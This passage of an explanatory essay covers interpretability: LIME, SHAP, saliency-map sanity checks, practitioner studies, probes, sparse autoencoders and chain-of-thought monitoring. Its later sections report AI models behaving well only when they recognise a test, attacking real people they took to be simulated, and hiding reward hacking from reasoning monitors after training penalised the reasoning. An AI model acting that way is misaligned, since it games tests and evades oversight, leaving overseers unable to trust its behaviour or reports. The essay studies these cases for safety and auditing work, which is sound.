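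Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. The fourth experiment fits this explanation, since the disadvantage disappeared once a warning drew attention to the apartment. The researchers suggest asking people for their own estimate first, warning them about unusual cases, and hiding the formula until they ask for it.

These results are evidence against showing every user a formula and expecting them to catch errors, but much weaker evidence against using a readable model. The researchers themselves found the fault by reading the formula, noticing the large weight on bathrooms and designing an apartment to exploit it. The participants were pricing one apartment after another and could not change the model. In a hospital, the researchers' role would correspond to that of experts who inspect a model before anyone uses it, and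 the participants' role to that of nurses working through a list of patients. Doctors might also do better than the public with a model of their own subject, but these experiments did not test that.

Correlated inputs caused confusion here as well. The formula with eight inputs had a negative weight on the total number of rooms, to offset the weights on bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers suspect that some participants took this for a mistake.

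### Replacing a language model with ordinary code

Companies that use language models as agents now face a similar choice. They usually cannot replace the model with a formula, but they can often move some of its work to ordinary deterministic code, which follows the same steps every time and which a programmer can read and test.

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relations, has moved in this direction with Agentforce, its product for building agents. In October 2025, Tech Brew's *How Salesforce is trying to get companies to trust agents* reported that a new version included Agent Script, a programming language meant to give customers "more determinism and more control". In December, The Information published Holmes and McLaughlin's *Salesforce Executives Say Trust in Large Language Models Has Declined*. The Decoder's summary, *Salesforce executives signal declining trust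 in large language models*, reported that Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president, said the company had been more confident in language models a year earlier. She blamed the models' randomness and tendency to ignore specific instructions. Agents also lost track of their task when users asked distracting questions.

Longport's account of the report describes a model that began to leave out instructions when given more than eight. Another account, on the blog Cygnus Alpha, describes Vivint, a home security company with 2.5 million customers, which told its agent to send a satisfaction survey after every conversation. The agent sometimes didn't send one, and no error message appeared. If an agent skipped the survey 2% of the time, 2,000 of every 100,000 customers would not get it, and staff might not notice for months. One line of code that runs when a conversation ends would send the survey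 every time, unless it had a bug.

Salesforce disputes that it has lost faith in the technology. Morgan's *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* reports that the company thinks this description oversimplifies its approach, and *What the “Salesforce Capitulated on LLMs” crowd reveals about the chatbot fallacy* also rejects the idea that Salesforce retreated. Salesforce's review of the year, *In 2025, AI Grew Up* (2025), says customers had stopped asking what AI could do next and started asking whether it was dependable enough for their most important work. Agent Script also came out before the December report, so the change was not a reaction to bad publicity. These accounts agree that Salesforce added fixed rules to make agents more predictable, but a measured drop in failures would be stronger evidence of how much the rules helped.

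Engineers can divide a task between a language model and ordinary code. Suppose a customer writes that a parcel arrived broken and asks for a refund. The language model identifies the refund request and finds the order number in the message. Code then looks up the order, checks that it is less than 30 days old, compares the amount with a limit, and either pays the refund or passes the case to an employee. Programmers can test each coded step separately, including at the exact limits. A language model can also write the code, as long as people review and test it before use.

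However, code handles only the situations somebody planned for. A customer's request for a refund for one item, a replacement for another and a new delivery address for both may fit none of the planned routes. Sabastian Niles, Salesforce's president and chief legal officer, told Tech Brew that trying to remove every false statement from a model's output might also remove some of its creativity. He said Agentforce lets customers combine generative AI with more deterministic actions. In a combined system, the language model still interprets what the customer wrote. If it mistakes a complaint for a refund request, the code will run the refund procedure as written, and engineers won't be able to tell from the code why the model misunderstood.

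## Explaining the opaque model afterwards

If no readable model predicts well enough, engineers can keep the opaque one and explain its outputs afterwards. The two best-known methods are LIME, which fits a simple model that approximates the opaque one around a single case, and SHAP, which splits a single prediction into contributions from each input. Both can explain any kind of model, because they only need to run it on altered inputs and record the results.

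### LIME: a simple model around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). To explain why a network labels a photograph "wolf", LIME divides the photograph into patches, greys out random sets of them and runs the network on each altered copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the network's output from which patches are still visible. The patches with the largest positive weights are the explanation. For text, LIME removes words instead of patches.

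LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box, x is the original input, z is an altered copy and z′ lists the parts of x that the copy keeps. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as a limit on the number of words in the explanation. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D² / σ²) is smaller for copies further from the original, where D is the distance and σ is a width the engineer chooses. A copy at distance σ counts 37% as much as the original, and one at 2σ counts 2%.

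The width of the neighbourhood can change the explanation. Suppose a model's predicted risk is flat until age 50 and then climbs. For a patient of 45, a narrow neighbourhood gives age a weight of zero, while a wide one gives it a positive weight. Each weight is accurate for its own neighbourhood. Ribeiro and colleagues also point out that image patches cannot explain some behaviour. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", for example, the label depends on the tone of the whole image and not on any single patch.

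### The husky and the wolf

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether explanations help people spot one. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

They showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine-learning course. It got eight right, but mistook a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

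| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably caused most of this change, but no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations. The task was also easy. The snow was plainly visible in the pictures, and nearly half the students had already suspected it. Nobody saw explanations of a good classifier, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have made students distrust a good model too.

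### SHAP: sharing out a prediction

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) on a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain among players. The players are the model's inputs, and the gain is the difference between the prediction for one case and the average prediction.

Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of death for the average patient and 40% for a patient with low blood pressure and fast breathing. Given only the blood pressure, the model would predict 20%, and given only the breathing, 14%. The credit each finding gets depends on which one comes first, so SHAP averages over both orders.

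| Order | Credit to blood pressure | Credit to breathing |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure first | 20 − 10 = 10 points | 40 − 20 = 20 points |
| Breathing first | 40 − 14 = 26 points | 14 − 10 = 4 points |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 18 points | 12 points |

The two values add up to the 30 points between 10% and 40%. For any number of inputs, the value for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

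where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, M is the total number of inputs, and f(S) is the prediction when the model knows only the inputs in S. With two inputs, both weights are ½, as in the table. Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only way of sharing out a prediction that meets three conditions: the values add up to the prediction, missing inputs get nothing, and an input's value never falls if the model changes so that the input contributes more.

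Without the low blood pressure, the prediction would fall by 26 points, from 40% to 14%, but SHAP gives the low blood pressure a value of 18 points. The two numbers differ because much of the risk comes from the combination of the two findings, and SHAP splits that part equally between them. A doctor could easily misread the 18 points as the amount the prediction would fall without the low blood pressure.

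The exact calculation also quickly becomes impractical. The 46 inputs in the pneumonia data have about 70 trillion subsets, so for most models SHAP samples some of them and estimates the rest.

A harder problem is how to calculate a prediction when an input is treated as unknown, since most models need a value for every input. One option is to fill the gap with values from other patients, as if the inputs were independent. Another is to use only patients who resemble this one in the known inputs. Suppose half of all patients have both asthma and wheezing, the other half have neither, and the model uses only asthma, which lowers the predicted risk from 12% to 8%. For a patient with both, the first option gives asthma −2 points and wheezing 0. The second gives them −1 each, because wheezing reveals that the patient has asthma. The first option is better for finding out what the model uses,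 but it requires SHAP to run the model on asthmatics who don't wheeze, and the data contain no such patients. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the faithfulness of Shapley explanations varies significantly with this choice.

SHAP might well have exposed the asthma fault in the Pittsburgh network. For a logistic regression with independent inputs, an input's SHAP value on the log-odds scale is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average. With a weight of −0.3 and asthma in 10% of patients, the SHAP value for asthma would be −0.27 for a patient who has it and +0.03 for everyone else. A doctor who saw the −0.27 would probably have objected. But engineers often rank inputs by the average size of their SHAP values over all patients, which for asthma is only 0.054. A fault that affects few patients can therefore end up near the bottom of the ranking.

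### What companies use explanations for

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with about fifty people at about thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools, and the rest described how their organisations used them. The most common explanations were scores for how much each input affected the model's output, usually Shapley values. Most of the people who used the explanations were machine-learning engineers debugging a model or checking it before deployment. Few organisations showed explanations to the people affected by a model's decisions.

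Some organisations gave loan officers, insurance analysts and content moderators a score for each input. They judged these scores by completeness, meaning whether they add up to the prediction. This is a weak test because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, a method designed to be complete passes it automatically. SHAP values would add up even if they credited the wrong inputs.

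*Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2023) found even less use of explanations to win users' trust. Only one of the 42 practitioners interviewed reported using explanation techniques in production for that purpose. Four said that people without machine-learning knowledge find the output hard to understand. Three distrusted the output themselves, and another had chosen an interpretable model for a regulated application. A third of the interviewees worked for one consulting company, so the numbers are a rough guide.

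One of the three who distrusted the tools complained that Shapley values showed a variable raising a prediction when it should have lowered it. Either the tool or the model may have been wrong. The asthma weight in Pittsburgh also had the "wrong" sign, but it described the model correctly. Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations generally treat experts' judgement as the standard for a good explanation. An engineer who dismisses every explanation that surprises an expert will also dismiss those that reveal faults in the model.

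Winning trust is still a common aim. *Position* (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of explanation methods. Of these, 58.8% named enhancing trust as a goal of a recent project, 52.9% named debugging, and only 8.8% named complying with regulations. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) found that experts used SHAP and LIME most in language projects, but that both need so much computing and memory that they are hard to apply directly to large language models. Users of those models more often read the model's written reasoning, which raises different problems.

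### Data scientists who trusted the charts

An accurate explanation doesn't help people who misread it. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. Five used SHAP to explain boosted trees. The other six used a GAM, the readable kind of model that Caruana, who also worked on this study, had fitted to the pneumonia data.

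The researchers had tampered with the data, for instance by changing the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, to imitate a common way of filling in missing values. This made predicted income jump at 38. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything suspicious about the jump. One participant ran a statistical test, saw that it agreed with SHAP about age and concluded, "All's good!" Only one noticed that a single type of employer appeared under three names. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

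Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists about the same models. About half saw charts whose labels the researchers had rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did. Overall, roughly two-thirds rated the model favourably for deployment. Some participants made up reasons for what they saw. One decided the model was right to score widowed people higher because they were more likely to have inherited assets.

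Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe what the scores meant in the charts explaining single predictions. People who used the GAM read the charts more accurately than those who used SHAP, but they were no less willing to deploy the model. Making a model readable therefore does not ensure that people read it critically. Participants with more machine-learning experience were more cautious. The survey may exaggerate the problem, since participants faced no consequences for a bad rating and could not explore the data themselves. The 11 people in the first study could explore the data, but they still missed most of the faults.

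### Heat maps that ignore the model

For images, explanations often take the form of a saliency map, a heat map of the pixels that matter most to the prediction. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. A map that explains what the network has learned should change as the weights are replaced.

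Maps from two methods changed. One method uses the gradient, which measures how much the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. The other, GradCAM, uses gradients at a late layer of the network. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM did not change, even when no learned weights were left. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using any model.

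In a second test, the team trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised the labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

Looking at these maps was a poor way to judge them. After the weights in several layers were randomized, a bird was still visible in the maps produced by Integrated Gradients. But the signs showing whether each pixel counted for or against the prediction were scrambled, and the correlation with the original map had fallen to about zero.

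*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the images used. If a picture contains a single object, maps from a trained network and a random network may both highlight it. The paper used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed the test. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be useful in some cases. Engineers also need to know much more than a pass can show, since it proves only that the map depends on the model in some way.

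### Shortcuts nobody suspects

The Pittsburgh team most wanted to find faults it had not thought of. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in image data to test whether explanations can reveal such faults. In one case, they added a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so that a network estimating bone age learned to use the tag. They counted a network as flawed if adding the shortcut to other images changed more than 85% of its answers to the category linked to that shortcut, and as sound if it changed fewer than 10%.

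When the X-ray contained the tag, heat maps from the flawed network highlighted it fairly well. On a scale where 1 means identical, their similarity to a perfect explanation ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method. But maps from the sound network also highlighted the tag on the same X-rays, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61, so an engineer who saw the tag highlighted could not be sure that the network used it. And no map could highlight the tag if the engineer looked only at X-rays without one. None of the methods reliably revealed a third kind of shortcut, a blurred background.

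The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend deploying a dog-breed classifier. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
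|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Effect of named concepts, such as stripes | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The only people who clearly rejected the flawed model had received a warning and seen the effect of named concepts. That method requires somebody to name the concept to test, so it works only for a shortcut that someone already suspects. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations were ineffective without a warning. The table does show a slight effect, since heat maps lowered the rating of the flawed model from 4 to 3 and left the sound one at 4. But a 3 is neutral and would not stop a deployment.

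They did not test LIME or SHAP, and they tested only images. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure how well explanations detect unknown shortcuts, and concludes more hopefully that some may be effective. But a measurable difference between the explanations of flawed and sound models helps an engineer only if they can recognise it without a sound model for comparison.

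### When explanations disagree

Engineers often run several explanation methods on the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had often seen methods disagree. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and towards granting it in another.

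Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. On data about criminal defendants, where the model used only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed well when both scored large regions (a rank correlation of 0.90), but two methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001, about what chance would produce.

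Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, since they may measure different things. Suppose a model adds 20 percentage points to the risk for any blood pressure below 60, and one patient in ten has such a pressure. For a patient at 45, the gradient is zero, because a slightly higher or lower pressure would change nothing. The SHAP value is 18 points, because the model adds 20 points for this patient and an average of 2 across all patients. An engineer who doesn't know the difference could conclude from the gradient that the model ignores blood pressure.

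Few practitioners had a good way to choose between conflicting explanations. In a second study, 14 people had encountered such disagreements at work. Seven relied on personal rules, such as using a favourite method, and five had no way to resolve them. Only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested SHAP and LIME on groups of models with similar accuracy. On one measure of faithfulness, where random explanations would score about 0, SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71 on Californian house prices. On wine quality, which has 11 correlated chemical inputs, they scored only 0.29 and 0.31. The explanations contained information about the models in both cases, but the amount depended on the data.

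*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to 116 features, or patterns of internal activity, in a language model. It compared the SHAP values with the effects of changing each feature directly. The values gave some indication of which features mattered, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.28, but did not reliably show whether a feature pushed the result up or down. That direction can matter more when deciding whether a model may be used. The Pittsburgh doctors would have objected to the idea that asthma lowers risk, not to the use of asthma as an input.

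### Finding faults without ruling them out

A defender of these tools can accept all this evidence and still use them to look for bugs. If an explanation points to a fault, the engineer can test for it, and the test can show whether the fault is real even if the explanation was unreliable. Rudin objects that a separate explanation cannot match the black box everywhere, but that matters less for finding bugs than for persuading a court or a patient.

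Ribeiro and colleagues provide good evidence for this use. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It scored 94.0% on held-out posts but only 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. A second classifier, trained on cleaned data, scored lower on the held-out posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%).

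Crowd workers who saw explanations from both classifiers were good at picking the one that did better on the web pages, even though the other had a higher test score. In another experiment, people with no machine-learning expertise marked words the first classifier should not use. Three rounds of this took just under 11 minutes and produced classifiers that did much better on the web pages. The bad words were easy to recognise because anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, but few people could tell whether a patch in an X-ray is irrelevant to a diagnosis.

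An explanation tool can be good at finding faults and still be unable to certify a model. Suppose 20 of 100 models have a certain shortcut, and the tool flags 16 of them, along with 32 of the 80 sound models. If engineers test all 48 flagged models, they find 16 faults and waste 32 tests, which may be well worth it. But four of the 52 unflagged models also have the shortcut. An unflagged model's chance of having it is therefore about 8%, down from 20% but still too high for a hospital. The tool would probably miss more models if nobody suspected the shortcut.

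### Checks before relying on an explanation

An engineer can find out how far to trust an explanation with a few checks:

1. **Measure the fit.** LIME's simple model should predict the black box's output on altered copies of the input. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting this fit to the user. If it is poor, the explanation describes some other model.
2. **Repeat the explanation.** Run it again with a different random sample, neighbourhood width or way of filling in missing inputs. If the top inputs or their signs change, the explanation reflects those choices as well as the model.
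3. **Randomise the model.** Replace the learned weights with random ones, or retrain on shuffled labels. An explanation that stays the same says nothing about what the model has learned.
4. **Remove the top inputs.** The prediction should change more than when the engineer removes the same number of inputs at random. It should also stay about the same if only the top inputs remain. Removing inputs can create unrealistic cases, so a large change is not conclusive.
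5. **Add an input that cannot matter.** After retraining with a column of random numbers, that column should get a score near zero. As *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) notes, low scores for irrelevant inputs are necessary for a correct explanation but not sufficient.
6. **Plant a shortcut.** Train one copy of the model on data with a known shortcut and another on data without it, then give both sets of explanations to colleagues who don't know which is which. This measures how many faults they miss and how many false alarms they raise.
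7. **Test the suspicion on the model itself.** If an explanation suggests that the model relies on a hospital tag, add the tag to some images, remove it from others and see whether the answers change. Adebayo and colleagues advise explaining images that contain the suspected shortcut, and for the category it is linked to, because other explanations may not show it.

Randomising weights, adding an input and planting a shortcut all require access to the model or its training data. A hospital that buys a proprietary model usually has neither, but it can test a specific suspicion directly if the supplier lets it run the model on altered records.

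## Looking inside language models and reading their reasoning

The explanation methods described so far work best on models that take a few dozen meaningful inputs and return one number. A large language model may take thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the prompt and the answer so far. For a 2,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, a method that scores every input, such as LIME or SHAP, would need about 2.5 million scores to cover the answer. Few of these scores would be useful, because a token such as "not" means little outside its sentence.

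Engineers also have no interpretable model to use instead. Researchers have made some progress on designing interpretable networks, but Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports no sign that the techniques will become efficient enough for the most advanced models.

Engineers can also gather evidence by measuring the activity inside the network while it works, or by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer.

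### Probes

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which its layers update one after another. *Mechanistic Interpretability for LLM Agents* (2026), a textbook chapter, describes this as refining information from layer to layer. Researchers with access to the network can record the list at any layer. This internal state is usually written h.

A linear probe uses h to estimate whether something is true, for example whether the model's answer is wrong:

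probability = sigmoid(w·h + b)

This is logistic regression again, with the network's internal numbers in place of age and blood pressure. The term w·h is the weighted sum, and the sigmoid function converts the total, w·h + b, into a probability. To train a probe, researchers might give the model 2,000 questions with known answers, record h at the end of each reply, label the replies right or wrong, and fit w and b. If h held only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights of 0.8, 0.5 and −0.4 and b = −1.5, the total would be −0.6 and the estimated chance of an error 35%. A real h has thousands of numbers, but calculating the sum still takes very little computation compared with running the model.

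*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cautions that probes need well-chosen data and detect correlations, not causes. If most of the false statements in the training examples are about money, a probe for dishonesty may learn to detect talk of money instead, just as the chest X-ray networks learned to recognise hospitals.

A probe can still be useful for deciding which answers to trust. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that researchers should judge interpretability work by the decisions it makes possible. They point to 2025 studies that used a model's internal mechanisms to spot failures on unfamiliar inputs while the model was running, and to predict errors on kinds of data it had not seen. An engineer could use such a signal to return the more reliable answers directly and send the doubtful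 ones to a person or a stronger model. Orgad and colleagues cite one system that routed questions by uncertainty and matched GPT-4 at up to 98% lower cost. Before using such a system, a hospital or bank would want to know how many serious errors got through, which the cost figure does not measure.

### Looking for features nobody has named

A probe can detect only what somebody has decided to look for, so finding unsuspected faults requires another method. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a neural network by what its internal parts compute, began by examining single units, called neurons. Amodei (2025) recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that some neurons could be understood this way, such as those in image models that responded to cars or wheels. But most neurons in language models responded to unrelated words and concepts.

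The cause is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each one over many neurons. Two neurons can hold three concepts if each concept is a direction at 120 degrees to the other two. Activity along one direction also registers on the others, but this causes little confusion if the three concepts rarely occur together.

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the mixture. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each internal state from a few items in a large dictionary of directions:

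ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training minimises |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

Each dᵢ is a direction, called a feature, and fᵢ is how active that feature is. The first part of the training penalty keeps the rebuilt state ĥ close to the real one. The second part pushes most of the fᵢ to zero, so only a few features account for any one state. People or another language model then read the texts on which a feature is most active and name the feature.

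Amodei, who runs Anthropic, reports that the company found more than 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. One responded to literal or figurative hedging or hesitation, and another to genres of music that express discontent. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case Anthropic had found at most about 3% of them. The rebuilt states are also approximate, and Google DeepMind's team sees no sign of that error going away. Finding no alarming features is therefore weak evidence that the model contains nothing alarming.

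Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and then cut back. It had expected probes built on a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but they mostly did not. Nanda, who leads the team, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes". Sparse autoencoders did reveal things nobody had been looking for, such as internal signals for whether a model knows facts about a particular person or thing. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) concludes that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations when researchers have none, but that simpler methods beat them once researchers know which concept they are looking for.

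For an engineer, this suggests using a sparse autoencoder to identify possible faults and another method to check them. Amodei describes an exercise of this kind at Anthropic. One team deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Unlike an engineer examining a new model, the investigating teams knew there was a fault to find.

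### Changing the state to test a cause

Researchers test whether a feature affects what the model does by changing the feature and watching the output. They have three common ways to do this.

| Intervention | What researchers change | What a change in output suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Remove the feature: h − (h·d)d, with d of length 1 | The model was using the feature |
| Steering | Add or subtract a direction: h + αd | The direction can push behaviour one way or the other |
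| Activation patching | Copy in the state from a run on a different input | That state carries the difference between the two inputs |

When Anthropic steered its model by amplifying a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations. Activation patching is more useful for tracing a decision. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk for a patient whose record says "man" and 30% for an identical record that says "woman". If researchers copy one layer's state from the second run into the first and the prediction rises to 28%, that state carries (28 − 20) / (30 − 20), or 80%, of the effect. Orgad and colleagues cite 2025 work suggesting that patching could reveal when a language model relies too heavily on a patient's demographic group.

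An intervention should also leave unrelated behaviour unchanged. If removing a supposed "dishonesty" feature also ruins a model's grammar, the feature does more than its name suggests. But a feature can matter even if removing it changes nothing. Google DeepMind points out that networks repair themselves, with other parts making up for the one that researchers disable.

The clearest case of such methods finding a failure is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Google DeepMind recounts that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers calculated the difference between the model's internal states when given a prompt like "you're in a test" and one like "you are talking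 to a real user". When they subtracted that difference from the model's internal states during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

The original 0% is unlikely to be due to chance. With a true rate of 8%, even 100 independent tests would all show no bad behaviour only about once in 4,000 tries. A more serious worry is that the subtraction itself damaged the model and caused some of the bad behaviour, which Google DeepMind calls a core difficulty of the method. Researchers can check for this by subtracting random directions of the same size, which should not have the same effect. But the true rate could also be higher than 8%, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested.

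The researchers got this result with a very incomplete understanding of the model. They did not know how it recognised tests, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple subtraction. They found the problem by following up a suspiciously good test score, not by searching the network without a lead.

### A bank's plan to read agents before they act

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Barclays researchers Tatsat and Shater (2026) want to use these methods on language models that work as agents. They describe how an agent may skip a tool it needs, use one it doesn't need, or take an action whose consequences show only afterwards. Ordinary logs record an action only after it has happened, which is too late to stop a payment.

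Tatsat and Shater's method takes the internal state just before each action and breaks it into features with a sparse autoencoder. Linear probes then use those features to estimate whether the agent needs a tool and how risky its next step is. They also look for the layers and features most closely linked to these decisions, and remove features to see whether they matter. In *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*, written for Risk.net in October 2026, Mannix (2026) described the system as a "research setup" that flags an agent about to do something risky.

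These probes are attractive mainly because they give a warning before the action, when the bank can still block it. The readable features may add less. Google DeepMind's results are a reason to compare these probes with plain ones trained directly on h, which are simpler and may do as well or better on unfamiliar cases. The probes also need labelled examples of risky actions. If those examples cover only large payments and deleted files, a probe may not detect an agent emailing a customer's records to the wrong person.

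A bank that rents a proprietary model usually cannot record the model's internal states, so it has to rely either on the provider to run probes or on what the model writes.

### Why written reasoning helps

A language model can do only limited calculation for each token. On a hard problem it can write down an intermediate result and use it later, much as a person multiplying two long numbers uses paper. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda argues that a model at the limits of its ability probably has to work this way, which makes it more likely to put key information in the text, where people can read it.

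People can read a chain of thought without special training, and a second language model can search thousands of them for signs of bad intent. Reading can also suggest why a model misbehaved. In the records of Mythos 5, for example, the model concluded that the real people it was attacking were part of a simulation. Nanda also suggests editing the text. An engineer could insert a conclusion that the situation is not a test, let the model continue, and see whether it behaves differently.

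A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. On an easy question, the model may instead reach an answer internally and then write a justification for it. Researchers can test faithfulness by adding a clue to each question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. Suppose the remark changes 100 answers to C. If only 40 of those chains of thought mention the professor, the other 60 omit what changed the answer, even if their reasoning sounds sensible.

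Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a test of this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test did not yet exist. A chain of thought that shows no problems is less reassuring when the model can control what it writes there, though this ability does not mean that the model is hiding anything.

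### What happened when Google's training penalised the reasoning

Engineers who see a model planning to cheat are tempted to train it not to write such plans. Google did this by accident in a small training run, where a penalty for shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task properly) also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng quotes measurements of the effect from Google's safety report.

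| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related wording in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Signs of cheating in the solutions increased, but an engineer who monitored only the wording would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half. If those signs tracked the real number of shortcuts, then for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 112 to about 459. The reasoning still revealed nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts at that point, so it remained useful as evidence, though less so than before.

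In a comparable run where Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training, which supports the idea that the penalty caused the change. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

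Written reasoning may become less informative even if nobody penalises it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Nanda argued that hard tasks force a model to write its steps down, but as models improve, fewer tasks are hard enough to do that.

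### How much assurance this can give

Amodei hopes that interpretability will become something like an MRI scan for AI, with a high chance of revealing a wide range of problems, including a tendency to deceive. He thinks behavioural tests cannot do this alone, because a deceptive model would pass them. He compares relying on them to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He also thinks opacity limits where models can be used. Companies keep language models out of some financial and safety-critical work because they cannot set limits on the models' errors, and the law bars opaque models from uses that require an explanation, such as mortgage decisions. In April 2025 he said Anthropic aimed to be able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

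Nanda once held a similar view but now rejects it. He agrees that models can fake good behaviour, but he thinks people who make this argument hold tests of behaviour to a standard that interpretability does not meet either. Superposition and the errors in current tools would prevent confident conclusions even if a model were not hiding anything. It is hardest to show that a model lacks something, such as deception, because researchers who find no sign of it cannot tell whether it was absent or they missed it. Nobody knows whether understanding 99% of a network would be enough.

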